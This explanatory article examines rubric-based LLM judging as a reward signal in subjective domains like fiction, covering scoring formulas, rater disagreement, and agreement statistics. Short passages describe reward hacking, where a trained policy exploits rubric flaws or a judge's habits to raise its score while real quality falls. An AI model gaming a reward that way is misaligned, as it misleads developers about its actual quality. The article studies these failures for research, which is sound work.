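# Rubric-Based Judging in Highly Subjective Domains: Why the Reward Signal Is Hard to Validate

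## What is rubric-based judging, and what makes a domain subjective?

Rubric-based judging uses a language model, the judge, to score open-ended text against a list of criteria, the rubric. A person or another model writes the rubric and usually gives each criterion a weight. The judge then reads an answer and marks which criteria it meets. Developers use the scores to compare finished systems. They also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model (the policy) produces answers, receives a score for each one, and gradually shifts towards the kinds of answers that scored higher.

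Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adapts three classroom forms. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric gives a separate grade for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no answers. Most training work uses the atomic form, whose answers are easy to add up.

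### From a prompt to a reward

Suppose the prompt is to write a short story about two brothers who sell their father's boat. The rubric has three criteria: the ending resolves the conflict (weight +5), the characters have distinct voices (+3), and the story uses clichés (−2). The policy writes several stories. For each story, the judge marks each criterion 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and a formula combines the marks into one score. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then measures how far each score is above or below the group's average, and makes above-average stories more likely and below-average ones less likely.

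The cliché criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that an answer avoids. With w for the weight of a criterion and g for the judge's mark (0 or 1), their reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

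To compute the score, we add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, and divide the total by the sum of all absolute weights. The result lies between 0 and 1. Here is the calculation for one story and two readers who differ only about the voices.

| Criterion | Weight | First reader | Second reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
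| The ending resolves the conflict | +5 | met: 5 | met: 5 |
| The characters have distinct voices | +3 | not met: 0 | met: 3 |
| The story uses clichés | −2 | avoided: 2 | avoided: 2 |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

One disputed mark changes the reward by 0.3, which can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the policy also wrote another story with a resolved ending, voices that both readers accept, and some clichés. Either reader would give it 8/10, or 0.8. Training pushes the policy towards this story if the judge marks like the first reader (0.8 against 0.7), and towards the original if the judge marks like the second (0.8 against 1.0).

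HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses a different formula. Its criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the scorer subtracts points for faults, divides the result by the total positive points available, and raises any negative score to zero. The first reader's marks would then give 5/8, or 0.625, and the second reader's would still give 1.0. The two formulas rank answers to the same prompt identically, except where the floor at zero gives bad answers the same score, so the choice of formula matters less here than the choice of reader.

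Under both formulas, meeting one criterion can make up for failing another. For example, a story with a resolved ending but indistinct voices and many clichés earns 0.5 under the formula above, the same score as a story with distinct voices and clean prose but no resolution. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the reward hacking in its medical experiments to this property. In reward hacking, a policy's score rises because it exploits flaws in the reward, while real quality stalls or falls.

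### Between a mechanical check and an overall impression

Rubrics fill a gap between two older kinds of reward: verifiable rewards and learned models of what people like. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a number matches the known answer. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a technical overview by Wolfe, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such checks, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned model. But these checks only work when a program can recognise the answer, so they can't be used to grade a short story.

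At the other extreme is holistic judgment, in which the judge reads the answer and gives one verdict, say a rating from 1 to 10, without scoring separate criteria. This works for any text, but nobody can see why an answer got a 7. Wolfe also lists several biases that such verdicts are prone to, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. A rubric breaks the verdict into marks that a person can inspect and dispute one at a time. Each mark still requires judgment rather than a mechanical check, though "the characters have distinct voices" is a narrower claim to judge than "this is a good story".

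*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, gave the method its common name. It treats a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. For the experiments, Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about as many in science, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best variant beat a policy that learned from plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt.

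Two details limit what this says about the weighted sum. The best variant did not use one: the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating, so the winner was a holistic judgment with a rubric as its guide. And GPT-4o-mini scored the policies on HealthBench as well as training them, which leaves room for the policy to have learned that judge's habits. (The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is largely free of this worry, since the questions have known answers.)

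The paper's larger limitation for matters of taste is that it covers only medicine and science. One criterion in a medical rubric is that the answer recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, which the model writing the rubric could copy from the reference answer. A story prompt has no such reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues list validation beyond medicine and science as future work.

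### Four reasons why raters disagree

The two readers of the boat story might disagree about the voices for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

One of them may have been careless, perhaps because she skimmed the dialogue, was tired, or looked only for dialect words. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. The interviewees mostly blamed such errors on fatigue and shortcuts, and seldom on cheating. Retraining the rater or dropping her ratings is a fair response.

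Raters may also disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. If the brothers' last exchange could be a reconciliation or a final goodbye, careful raters can split over whether the ending resolves the conflict. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where whether the sentence is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the rater may not know. In medicine, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the odds of disagreement between physicians were about two and a half times as high when information that someone could have supplied was missing, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. A benchmark designer can add missing facts, whereas a story may leave them out on purpose.

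A vague criterion produces the same split. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a rubric for pictures of guide canes that required the body of the cane to have white "sections". One rater took this to mean at least two, but the designer had meant one or more. Writing "at least one section" would have removed the ambiguity. "Distinct voices" is also vague, since one reader may check whether the brothers use different vocabulary while another checks whether they see the world differently.

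Finally, the readers may differ in taste or values. They can both read a clear text closely and agree on what the criterion means, yet one still hears two voices where the other hears one author, and neither is mistaken. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between disagreement that is noise, which a project should resolve, and disagreement that is signal, which it should keep. A difference of taste is signal. How often such differences occur varies by task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that subjectivity was the dominant source of disagreement in labelling offensive language.

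Of the four reasons, only carelessness is clearly the rater's error, but all four look the same in the data, where one rater gives a 1 and another gives a 0. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers of labelling projects who often treated all low agreement as error. These managers rejected the work of large groups of raters, without paying them, over items that were probably unclear. Asking the same rater again some weeks later is a partial test, because someone who gives the same minority answer twice was probably not careless the first time. But hardly anyone runs this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

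The boundaries between the four are also less clear than the list suggests. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between item and guideline, so a criterion can be clear for ninety stories and vague for the next ten. Sharper wording can also remove a difference of taste from the data without settling it. If the criterion becomes "each brother has a catchphrase that the other never uses", raters will agree almost perfectly, but they will no longer be rating voice.

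### One prompt, two kinds of criterion

A single rubric can mix objective and subjective criteria, whether the domain is usually called objective, like medicine, or subjective, like fiction. For example, a story prompt might set an 800-word limit and ask for an original premise. A program can check the length, but a judgment of originality depends on what the reader has read before and how much she cares about novelty.

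Some training methods use this split. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied instruction following, where prompts often contain explicit requirements. They instructed a model to write checking code only for requirements about syntax or format, such as punctuation or the number of paragraphs, and only when it was certain that the code would be exact. A judge assessed everything else. Medical rubrics can also be mixed. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate theirs list empathy and patient-centredness alongside factual correctness.

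Subjectivity is also a matter of degree. *In Search of Ambiguity* places tasks on a scale from questions with a single correct answer to pure opinion, such as a favourite colour. In the wide middle of the scale, the answer is only partly constrained, and most criteria for fiction belong there. For instance, a reader who says a story has distinct voices is wrong if only one character ever speaks, but sensible readers will disagree about a broad range of stories. It seems most useful to call a domain highly subjective when such criteria carry most of the weight in a typical rubric. If the word limit were added to the boat-story rubric with a weight of +1, a program could settle only 1 point out of 11.

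### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues warn against taking reliability as evidence of validity, since raters can all misread a concept in the same way.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that editing rubrics for news summaries made judges more reliable but, as measured against expert ratings, not detectably more valid. Five judge models from three companies applied the same rubrics. Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller criteria, found those on which the judges disagreed most, and had another model rewrite them for clarity without seeing any human ratings. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from about 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement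 and 0 is the level expected by chance. Making the same kind of edit to other, randomly chosen criteria produced little of this gain, so targeting the criteria with the most disagreement mattered. The judges' agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, changed by an estimated −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

The gain in consensus was modest, and on the other two datasets (medical conversations and casual dialogue) neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. Still, one clear case is enough to show that the two properties do not always go together.

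Han and Kim could at least compare their judges with a human standard, the average of three experts' scores. The equivalent standard for the boat story would be 0.85, the average of the two readers' scores of 0.7 and 1.0. A judge that returned 0.85 every time would match that standard exactly but agree with neither reader.

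## Why do written criteria capture less of what matters when there is no right answer?

A weighted rubric rests on three assumptions: someone can list the important qualities before reading any answers, a judge can assess each quality separately, and the weighted sum of the marks reflects the answer's overall quality. Any of these assumptions can also fail in medicine or science, but a known answer or a patient's outcome may expose the failure. With a story, the only evidence that the rubric missed something is the opinion of some readers that it did.

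### One story, three failures

Suppose the policy writes a version of the boat story in which the brothers talk only about the trailer, the buyer and the price. Neither mentions their father, yet by the last page clearly neither has forgiven him. Many readers would call this silence the best thing in the story. It is hard to name such a quality before reading the story, and the rubric has no criterion for it, so the story would score the same without it. After reading the story, the rubric's author could easily add one, such as "the strongest feeling goes unspoken", but then a good story in which the brothers finally shout at each other would lose marks.

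Suppose the older brother talks in stock phrases because he is avoiding the subject. The clichés are the reason his voice differs from his brother's, so a judge can't sensibly assess the two criteria separately. But clichés lower the total score by 0.2 (2 points out of 10) in every story, whether they ruin the prose or help define a character. The rubric's author could add a criterion for this case, such as "clichés appear only in dialogue that they suit". But ten criteria form 45 pairs that might interact, and the author would have to foresee which pairs matter.

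Summing the weights also lets merits offset a fault. Suppose the last paragraph explains that the boat stood for the father's love, which for some readers spoils everything before it. Adding this fault to the rubric with a weight of −2 brings the total of the absolute weights to 12. A story with this ending and every other merit scores 10/12, or 0.83. A plainer story, whose only fault is that the brothers sound alike, scores 9/12, or 0.75, and ranks lower. Only a weight above 10, more than all the other criteria together, would guarantee that a story with the fault never beats one without it. That weight would also heavily penalize a fable, where a stated moral is part of the form.

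Judges make such trades even when the rubric marks a criterion as essential. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, mostly to chat, coding and science prompts, with an expert-written rubric for each prompt. In one case, the rubric required both a real NFL quarterback and screenplay format. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other used a real player, but it was set in college and wasn't a screenplay. The judge noted that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

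*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* prevents this with a stricter rule, under which an image passes only if it meets every criterion. But the resulting score doesn't show how close an image came to passing. None of 50 generated pictures of a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, passed when a researcher applied the rubric by hand. Under GRPO, a group of images that all scored zero would give the policy nothing to learn from.

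### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

The argument is older than language models. D. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of educational assessment, set it out in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). The paper examines the common university practice of announcing marking criteria before students start work, which is meant to make marking more open and objective.

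Sadler starts from the discrepancies that experienced markers notice between their overall judgment of a piece of work and its scores on the criteria. Work that strikes them as brilliant can fail to get the highest total, and work that does well on every criterion can seem mediocre. When they look for the reason, they often find a quality that matters in this piece but isn't among the criteria.

He argues that better-written criteria won't remove these discrepancies. Too many qualities could matter to list them all, and different ones matter in different pieces. The criteria also overlap, so one strength may earn credit twice. Words such as "coherent" have no sharp boundary. Markers learn what they mean from examples, and a longer definition only adds more words with the same problem. On this account, a competent marker judges the work as a whole, then uses whichever criteria explain that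 judgment. A preset list reverses this order by making the marker build a verdict from qualities chosen before the work existed.

This argument rests on examples and teaching experience, and it leaves open whether the overall impression or the sum of the criteria is wrong when the two disagree. A marker may find an essay brilliant partly because its tone is confident or because the essay she read just before was weak. A defender of rubrics can say that the criteria are there to correct such impressions.

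Experts' overall scores can differ from their ratings on written criteria, even on tasks much less subjective than fiction. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used an existing instruction-following dataset in which the same experts rated each answer twice, once with an overall score from 1 to 5 and once by answering yes-or-no questions about the prompt's requirements. The overall scores and the shares of requirements met had a Kendall's tau of about 0.53. Tau compares how two sets of scores order the same items, from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Ignoring ties, 0.53 means that about three in four pairs of answers come out in the same order. Some of the remaining difference is random error in both sets of scores, and some may come from counting all requirements equally.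 It does not come from comparing two groups of raters, because the same experts gave both ratings.

Large testing programmes seem to know about the problem. Huynh and colleagues reproduce the guidance for scoring one set of essays by American eighth-graders. It tells raters to go by their overall impression and to rely heavily on sample essays that a committee has already scored. It also lists features for each score, but warns that the list "cannot perfectly describe every response". A later project scored the same essays on separate criteria. These included spelling and grammar, which the original guidance had told raters to ignore, but left out awareness of the audience, which the original had included.

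### Judging creativity without criteria

If a list of criteria fails to capture part of a work's quality, raters could judge without one. The psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a method for this in *Social Psychology of Creativity: A Consensual Assessment Technique* (1982). She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

The procedure follows from the definition. People do the same simple task, such as making a collage from the same materials or writing a short poem. Judges who know the field then rate every piece for creativity. They don't discuss the pieces, and the researcher gives them no training or criteria. Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order and rates them against one another, rather than against the best work in the field. The judges also rate technical quality and appeal, so that the researcher can check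 whether the creativity ratings measure anything beyond those two qualities.

Amabile reported eight studies with schoolchildren and undergraduates. The reliability of the panels was usually above 0.7 and often above 0.8. This seems to count against the view that raters need explicit criteria to agree.

The figure describes the panel's average rating, though, and a panel can be reliable when its members are not. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k judges whose ratings correlate at r with one another:

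$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With ten judges, a panel reliability of 0.8 requires an average correlation of only 0.29 between pairs of judges. Two experts from such a panel might therefore disagree about many poems, even though another ten experts would produce a similar average. That average is a steady standard for checking a judge model, but a model that matches it won't necessarily predict any one reader's judgments well.

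A deeper objection is that the definition treats agreement as truth. Ten poets from the same workshop may share the same tastes, yet any poem they agree is creative counts as creative. They are most likely to disagree about a strange and original poem. Amabile's participants were also mostly amateurs, whose work presumably varied widely in quality. A panel may find it much harder to agree about fifty competent stories from the same language model.

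Each judge compared poems within a set, so ratings from different sets can't be compared. This matters less for training with GRPO, which also uses only comparisons within a group. In practice, though, a training run may need scores for hundreds of thousands of stories, more than any panel of poets could supply. A panel also gives no reasons for its ratings, so a developer can't see which of the policy's habits they reward.

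### Where rubrics do raise agreement

Most of the considerable evidence in favour of rubrics concerns reliability. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies from education and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, address a specific topic, and come with sample answers or training for raters. It did not find that using a rubric is enough to make judgments valid.

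The samples and the training are partly responsible for this. As Sadler would expect, raters learn what "well organised" means partly from seeing organised and disorganised essays. A language model is often given a rubric without samples or training in how to apply it.

Huynh and colleagues tested what happens when a judge model gets such help. They took human scores for three sets of school essays and for the instruction-following answers, and had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score the same texts under different versions of the rubrics. In one version, the judge scored all criteria in a single prompt. In another, it scored each criterion in a separate prompt, so that earlier scores couldn't influence later ones. An edited version also used separate prompts, and added three scored examples and, where available, background on the task. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, measured as Kendall's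 tau with the human scores.

| What the judge scored | All criteria together | Each criterion separately | Separately, with examples and any context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word choice, persuasive essay | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Content, essay about a text | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| Requirements met, instruction following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |

The examples and context helped substantially with word choice, arguably the most subjective item here, but hardly at all with content. In instruction following, nearly all the gain came from separating the criteria. The effects also depended on the judge. For Llama, adding the examples and context to the separate prompts lowered agreement on word choice from 0.547 to 0.507. Splitting the verdict into criteria did not always improve agreement. In instruction following, GPT-4o agreed better with people when both gave one overall score (0.536,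 or 0.585 with examples) than when both answered the separate questions.

GPT-4o's agreement with human scores depended more on the item being judged than on the rubric's wording. For the overall scores in instruction following, its tau with the average human score was 0.792 where all three experts agreed, 0.559 where two agreed, and 0.220 where none did. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the average of three conflicting scores is a poor target, but no edit to a rubric closed a gap that large.

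In the experiment, only the judges received the edited rubrics, and the human scores came from earlier projects. The study therefore shows that better instructions can move a judge towards existing human scores, but not that the edited rubrics would have brought the human raters closer to one another.

The most impressive gains come from *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that learns directly from human scores. It converts a rubric into a fixed checklist used for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its marks with evidence from the text, which a program checks where it can. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the marks into a final score. On argumentative student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71 on a chance-corrected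 scale that penalises large misses more heavily. The best of the other methods reached 0.49. The main comparison favours the new method because the others were not fitted to human scores, although Hong and colleagues report from further tests that fitting alone does not explain the gain. Results for summaries were mixed. With the smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached 0.21, while a simpler checklist reached 0.26.

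The fitted model's inputs include the products of pairs of scores, so good organisation can count for more when the content is also good, which a weighted sum doesn't allow. This relaxes two of the assumptions behind a rubric, since the weights and some of the interactions come from human scores instead of from the rubric's author. For school essays, the 200 human scores can come from trained raters with a common standard, but a model fitted to scores for short stories would learn the taste of whoever supplied them.

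### When a rubric is worse than none

In training, a language model usually writes the rubrics, because hiring people to write thousands of them is expensive. To measure how much worse these rubrics can be, Zhang and colleagues had two people and one model use each kind of rubric to choose the better answer in 100 of their pairs, where the preferred answer was already known.

| Who chose | With human-written rubrics | With rubrics written by Gemini |
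| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 92.0% correct | 61.0% correct |
| Gemini | 83.0% correct | 54.0% correct |

Random guessing would score 50%. The people did better than Gemini when both used human rubrics, but people using Gemini's rubrics did far worse than Gemini using human ones. On the full benchmark, seven judge models scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own.

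A rubric can mislead a capable reader. For example, one prompt asks for Java code that converts database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this and define which cases it covers. The generated rubric accepts the demand for full coverage and requires particular software libraries. It therefore favours an answer that falsely claims to cover everything over one that admits its limits.

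It is unclear how far this applies to matters of taste, because the benchmark has no creative-writing category and its construction removed most of what makes taste difficult. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping the criteria on which the annotators agreed and deleting subjective ones. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs in which the worse answer looked better on the surface or the reasoning contained hidden errors, so the percentages describe hard cases. They acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

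The 31-point gap therefore shows that a bad rubric can spoil competent people's judgment on questions where experts can agree on what matters. It does not show that a human-written rubric would bring readers of fiction to 92%, or that such a figure would mean anything, since there may be no correct choice between two stories. Comparing rubrics for the boat story by two different novelists would help most here, because the choice of novelist might matter as much as the choice between a novelist and Gemini.

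The same doubt applies to another of the benchmark's measures. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations. That is often fair for a coding prompt, but when the prompt asks for a story, a criterion missing from one expert's list might be the most important one to another expert.

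A poor rubric can also do worse than no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, and 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone. On a larger set of human preferences between chatbot answers, which is closer to taste, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points on the same tests. Some of these errors may be ties, since a few broad criteria will often give both answers the same total.

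Much of the harm came from writing criteria before seeing any answers. When GPT-4o could see sample answers while writing its rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8% on the first test. On the chatbot preferences it reached only 64.7%, still slightly below the judge with no rubric. This fits Sadler's claim that the relevant criteria become visible only in the work, although his examples had no right answers, unlike most of the first test.

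Shen and colleagues then refine the rubric in a loop, starting from eight sample answers. If more than two of these meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. A filter removes near-duplicates and criteria that score a weak model's answer higher than a strong model's. The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, an average rubric on the first test has grown from about 7 criteria to 20. A final step gives less weight to criteria that tend to produce the same verdict. With this procedure, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on the first test and 73.7% on the chatbot preferences, the best result for both.

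The reasoning behind the loop also shows why it is harder to apply to taste. Let μ be the list of the criteria's "edges", where an edge is how far a criterion leans, on average, towards the better answer. Let w be the weights and Σ the matrix that describes the size of the criteria's errors and how far those errors go together. In simplified form, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

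A rubric errs less often when its criteria have more total edge, and more often when they make the same mistakes. A criterion that tends to favor the worse response has a negative edge, which lowers the total, so including it can make the rubric's judgments worse.

All of this assumes that one answer is better. Suppose half of all readers prefer the boat story with an open ending and half prefer a resolved one. A criterion about the ending is highly informative about each reader's preference, but its edge across all readers is zero. The filter wouldn't detect this split. It would keep or discard the criterion depending on which kind of ending the stronger model writes.

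### Agreement by omission

A precise criterion can hide disagreement among the people it concerns. For the study of cultural images, GPT-4o wrote a rubric for pictures of guide canes, which blind people hold across the body to detect obstacles. One criterion was that the cane be mainly white with a distinctive red band near the bottom. Two raters could check this and hardly ever disagree. But blind and low-vision participants in the study's workshops disagreed about whether a cane with red tape was an appropriate picture at all. The researchers learned that a red band often signals that the user is deaf-blind. GPT-4o's criterion required the band, with no indication that people disagreed about it.

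The researchers handled the dispute differently, by leaving red tape out of their own rubric. They excluded every highly contested criterion and kept the 5 to 10 features that participants agreed were most essential. They acknowledge that this choice risks reproducing the dominant view. It also makes the rubric suggest more agreement than there was in the community. For the Pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu, participants disagreed with one another about 63% of the workshop images. Yet the rubric's verdict matched the majority on 81% of them, partly because the researchers had built the rubric from those same discussions. To turn opinions into labels, the researchers counted a participant's "needs improvement" rating as appropriate and a tied vote as inappropriate. Under another rule, some of the same opinions would have produced the opposite label.

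Developers can raise agreement by dropping the criteria that people dispute or those that the judge applies badly. In the image study, GPT-4o applied the community's criteria and agreed with a human annotator 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether dots formed valid braille cells and 46% on whether a drum's head was made of the right material. These criteria have right answers, so the judge was making mistakes. Community members considered many of the criteria it applied badly highly important. If a developer kept only the reliable criteria, the rubric would still check the cane's colour but would no longer check whether a blind person could read the braille.

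Model-written rubrics already tend in this direction. Zhang and colleagues had another model rate about 1,300 criteria for how rigid they were and how necessary to the request. It rated 13.7% of the model-written criteria as rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones. The difference is modest and depends on a model's ratings. For fiction, though, rigid criteria are the easiest to agree on. If the boat-story rubric included the word limit, a developer who selected criteria by agreement alone would keep that criterion and drop the one about the brothers' voices.

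## How far do people agree, and what limit does that put on checking a judge?

A developer who keeps only the criteria that raters agree on must choose how to measure agreement, and that choice can determine which criteria are kept. It also affects how good a judge looks, because the usual check is to compare the judge's marks with people's. No judge can agree with everyone when people disagree with one another.

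### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two raters who toss coins to choose between "met" and "not met" will agree on about half of the items. If each marks "met" at random nine times in ten, they will agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

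$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the percentage agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave as many "met" marks as they actually did but assigned them at random. If one rater marks a share *a* of the items as met and the other a share *b*, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative below that.

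Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the marks and paired them at random. With two raters and a yes-or-no criterion, $D_o$ is the share of items on which they differ. If there are $n$ marks, $n_1$ of them "met" and $n_0$ "not met", then $D_e = 2n_1n_0/(n(n-1))$. Basic kappa needs two raters who marked the same items, whereas alpha works with any number of raters and with missing marks. On a rating scale, alpha can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

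Suppose two readers mark 100 versions of the boat story on two criteria.

| | The characters have distinct voices | The brothers sell the boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both readers: met | 40 | 94 |
| Only the first reader: met | 10 | 3 |
| Only the second reader: met | 10 | 3 |
| Both readers: not met | 40 | 0 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.03 |
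| Alpha | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The second criterion restates the prompt, so nearly every story meets it. Each reader marked three stories as failing, but they chose different ones. Their 94% agreement is slightly below what chance would produce, so kappa and alpha are slightly negative.

### When almost every answer passes

The same thing happens with real graders. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors used 36 criteria to grade each of 55 draft research proposals by computer science undergraduates. These are the results for five of the yes-or-no criteria.

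| Criterion | Marked as met | Raw agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pages | 97% | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Template used | 98% | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Methodology: completeness | 55% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Relevance of the problem | 83% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Methodology: details | 47% | 0.49 | −0.01 |

Two of these criteria have the same alpha, −0.01, despite very different rates of agreement. The instructors agreed about the template on nearly every draft, but they agreed about the details of the methodology on fewer than half, about as often as if each had tossed a coin.

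When failures are rare, a chance-corrected agreement score can also depend on very few items. The figures for the template imply that the instructors disagreed about two drafts and never failed the same one. The figures for the page limit imply that they disagreed about one draft and both failed another. Changing one disputed draft to a shared failure therefore moves alpha from −0.01 to 0.66.

Zyska and colleagues conclude that raw agreement is the more informative measure for skewed criteria. It is a reasonable way to estimate whether another instructor would give a student the same mark, but it is less helpful for checking a judge. A judge that marked every template as correct without reading the draft would agree with the instructors 98% of the time. Neither measure can show whether raters recognise failures when the sample contains hardly any. Collecting more failing drafts would help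 more than choosing a different coefficient.

Raw agreement can also make raters look more consistent than they are on criteria with more than two scores. Zyska and colleagues use a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 0 to 2, scores that differ by one point count as 0.75. On one such criterion, how well the draft sets out its problem, weighted agreement was 0.85 but alpha was about zero. Weighted agreement of 0.85 could mean that the instructors gave the same score to as few as 40% of the drafts.

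Weighted agreement averaged 0.79 across all 36 criteria, and alpha averaged 0.20. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The first group of instructors graded during the semester, when marks counted, and were told to resolve doubts in the student's favour. The second group graded afterwards without that rule and were stricter on most criteria.

### Agreement by criterion and by task

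Raters' agreement on a criterion can vary from task to task even when its wording stays the same. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had marked each answer. Every task included a criterion for coherence, scored from 0 to 3, and its alpha ranged from 0.23 for a question about failing eyesight to 0.64 for one about pilots' pay. The criterion for whether an economics answer reached a clear conclusion had an alpha between 0.04 and 0.54, depending on the task. Baumartz and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to one rater.

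By convention, an alpha above 0.8 is good and one above about 0.67 is tentatively acceptable. In economics, only 5 of 31 measures reached the lower threshold. Three checked whether the student had made a serious attempt and two were total scores, so no criterion about the substance of an answer reached it. In medicine, 32 of 72 measures reached it, mostly criteria for whether the student had named a particular diagnosis, treatment or complication.

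Low agreement on a criterion doesn't mean that the criterion is subjective. Each medical task had a criterion about whether the student had identified the most likely diagnosis. Alpha for this criterion was 0.70 in the eyesight task but only 0.12 in a task about a toddler's ear infection, where the raters were unanimous on 27.5% of the answers. Medical knowledge should largely settle whether a student has identified the diagnosis, so the raters probably differed over what counted as identifying it.

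Total scores had an alpha between 0.57 and 0.75, higher than for most single criteria. Disagreements partly cancel out when the marks are added up, since one rater may be strict about conclusions and another about coherence. This is somewhat reassuring for rubrics used in training, where the total is the reward. But easy cases probably account for some of the agreement. When a rater decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, every other criterion got the lowest mark, which would bring raters' totals closer together on the worst answers. Two raters can also reach the same total for different reasons.

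Agreement can be higher on a criterion that sounds like a matter of taste than on one that sounds measurable. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for rubric-based judging and a test set of 100 chatbot conversations. A language model wrote the conversations, and each came with reference labels for six criteria. A second annotation of 50 conversations, made without access to those labels, agreed with them at a kappa of 0.87 on how natural the answer sounded, 0.62 on factual accuracy and 0.51 on whether the length was right.

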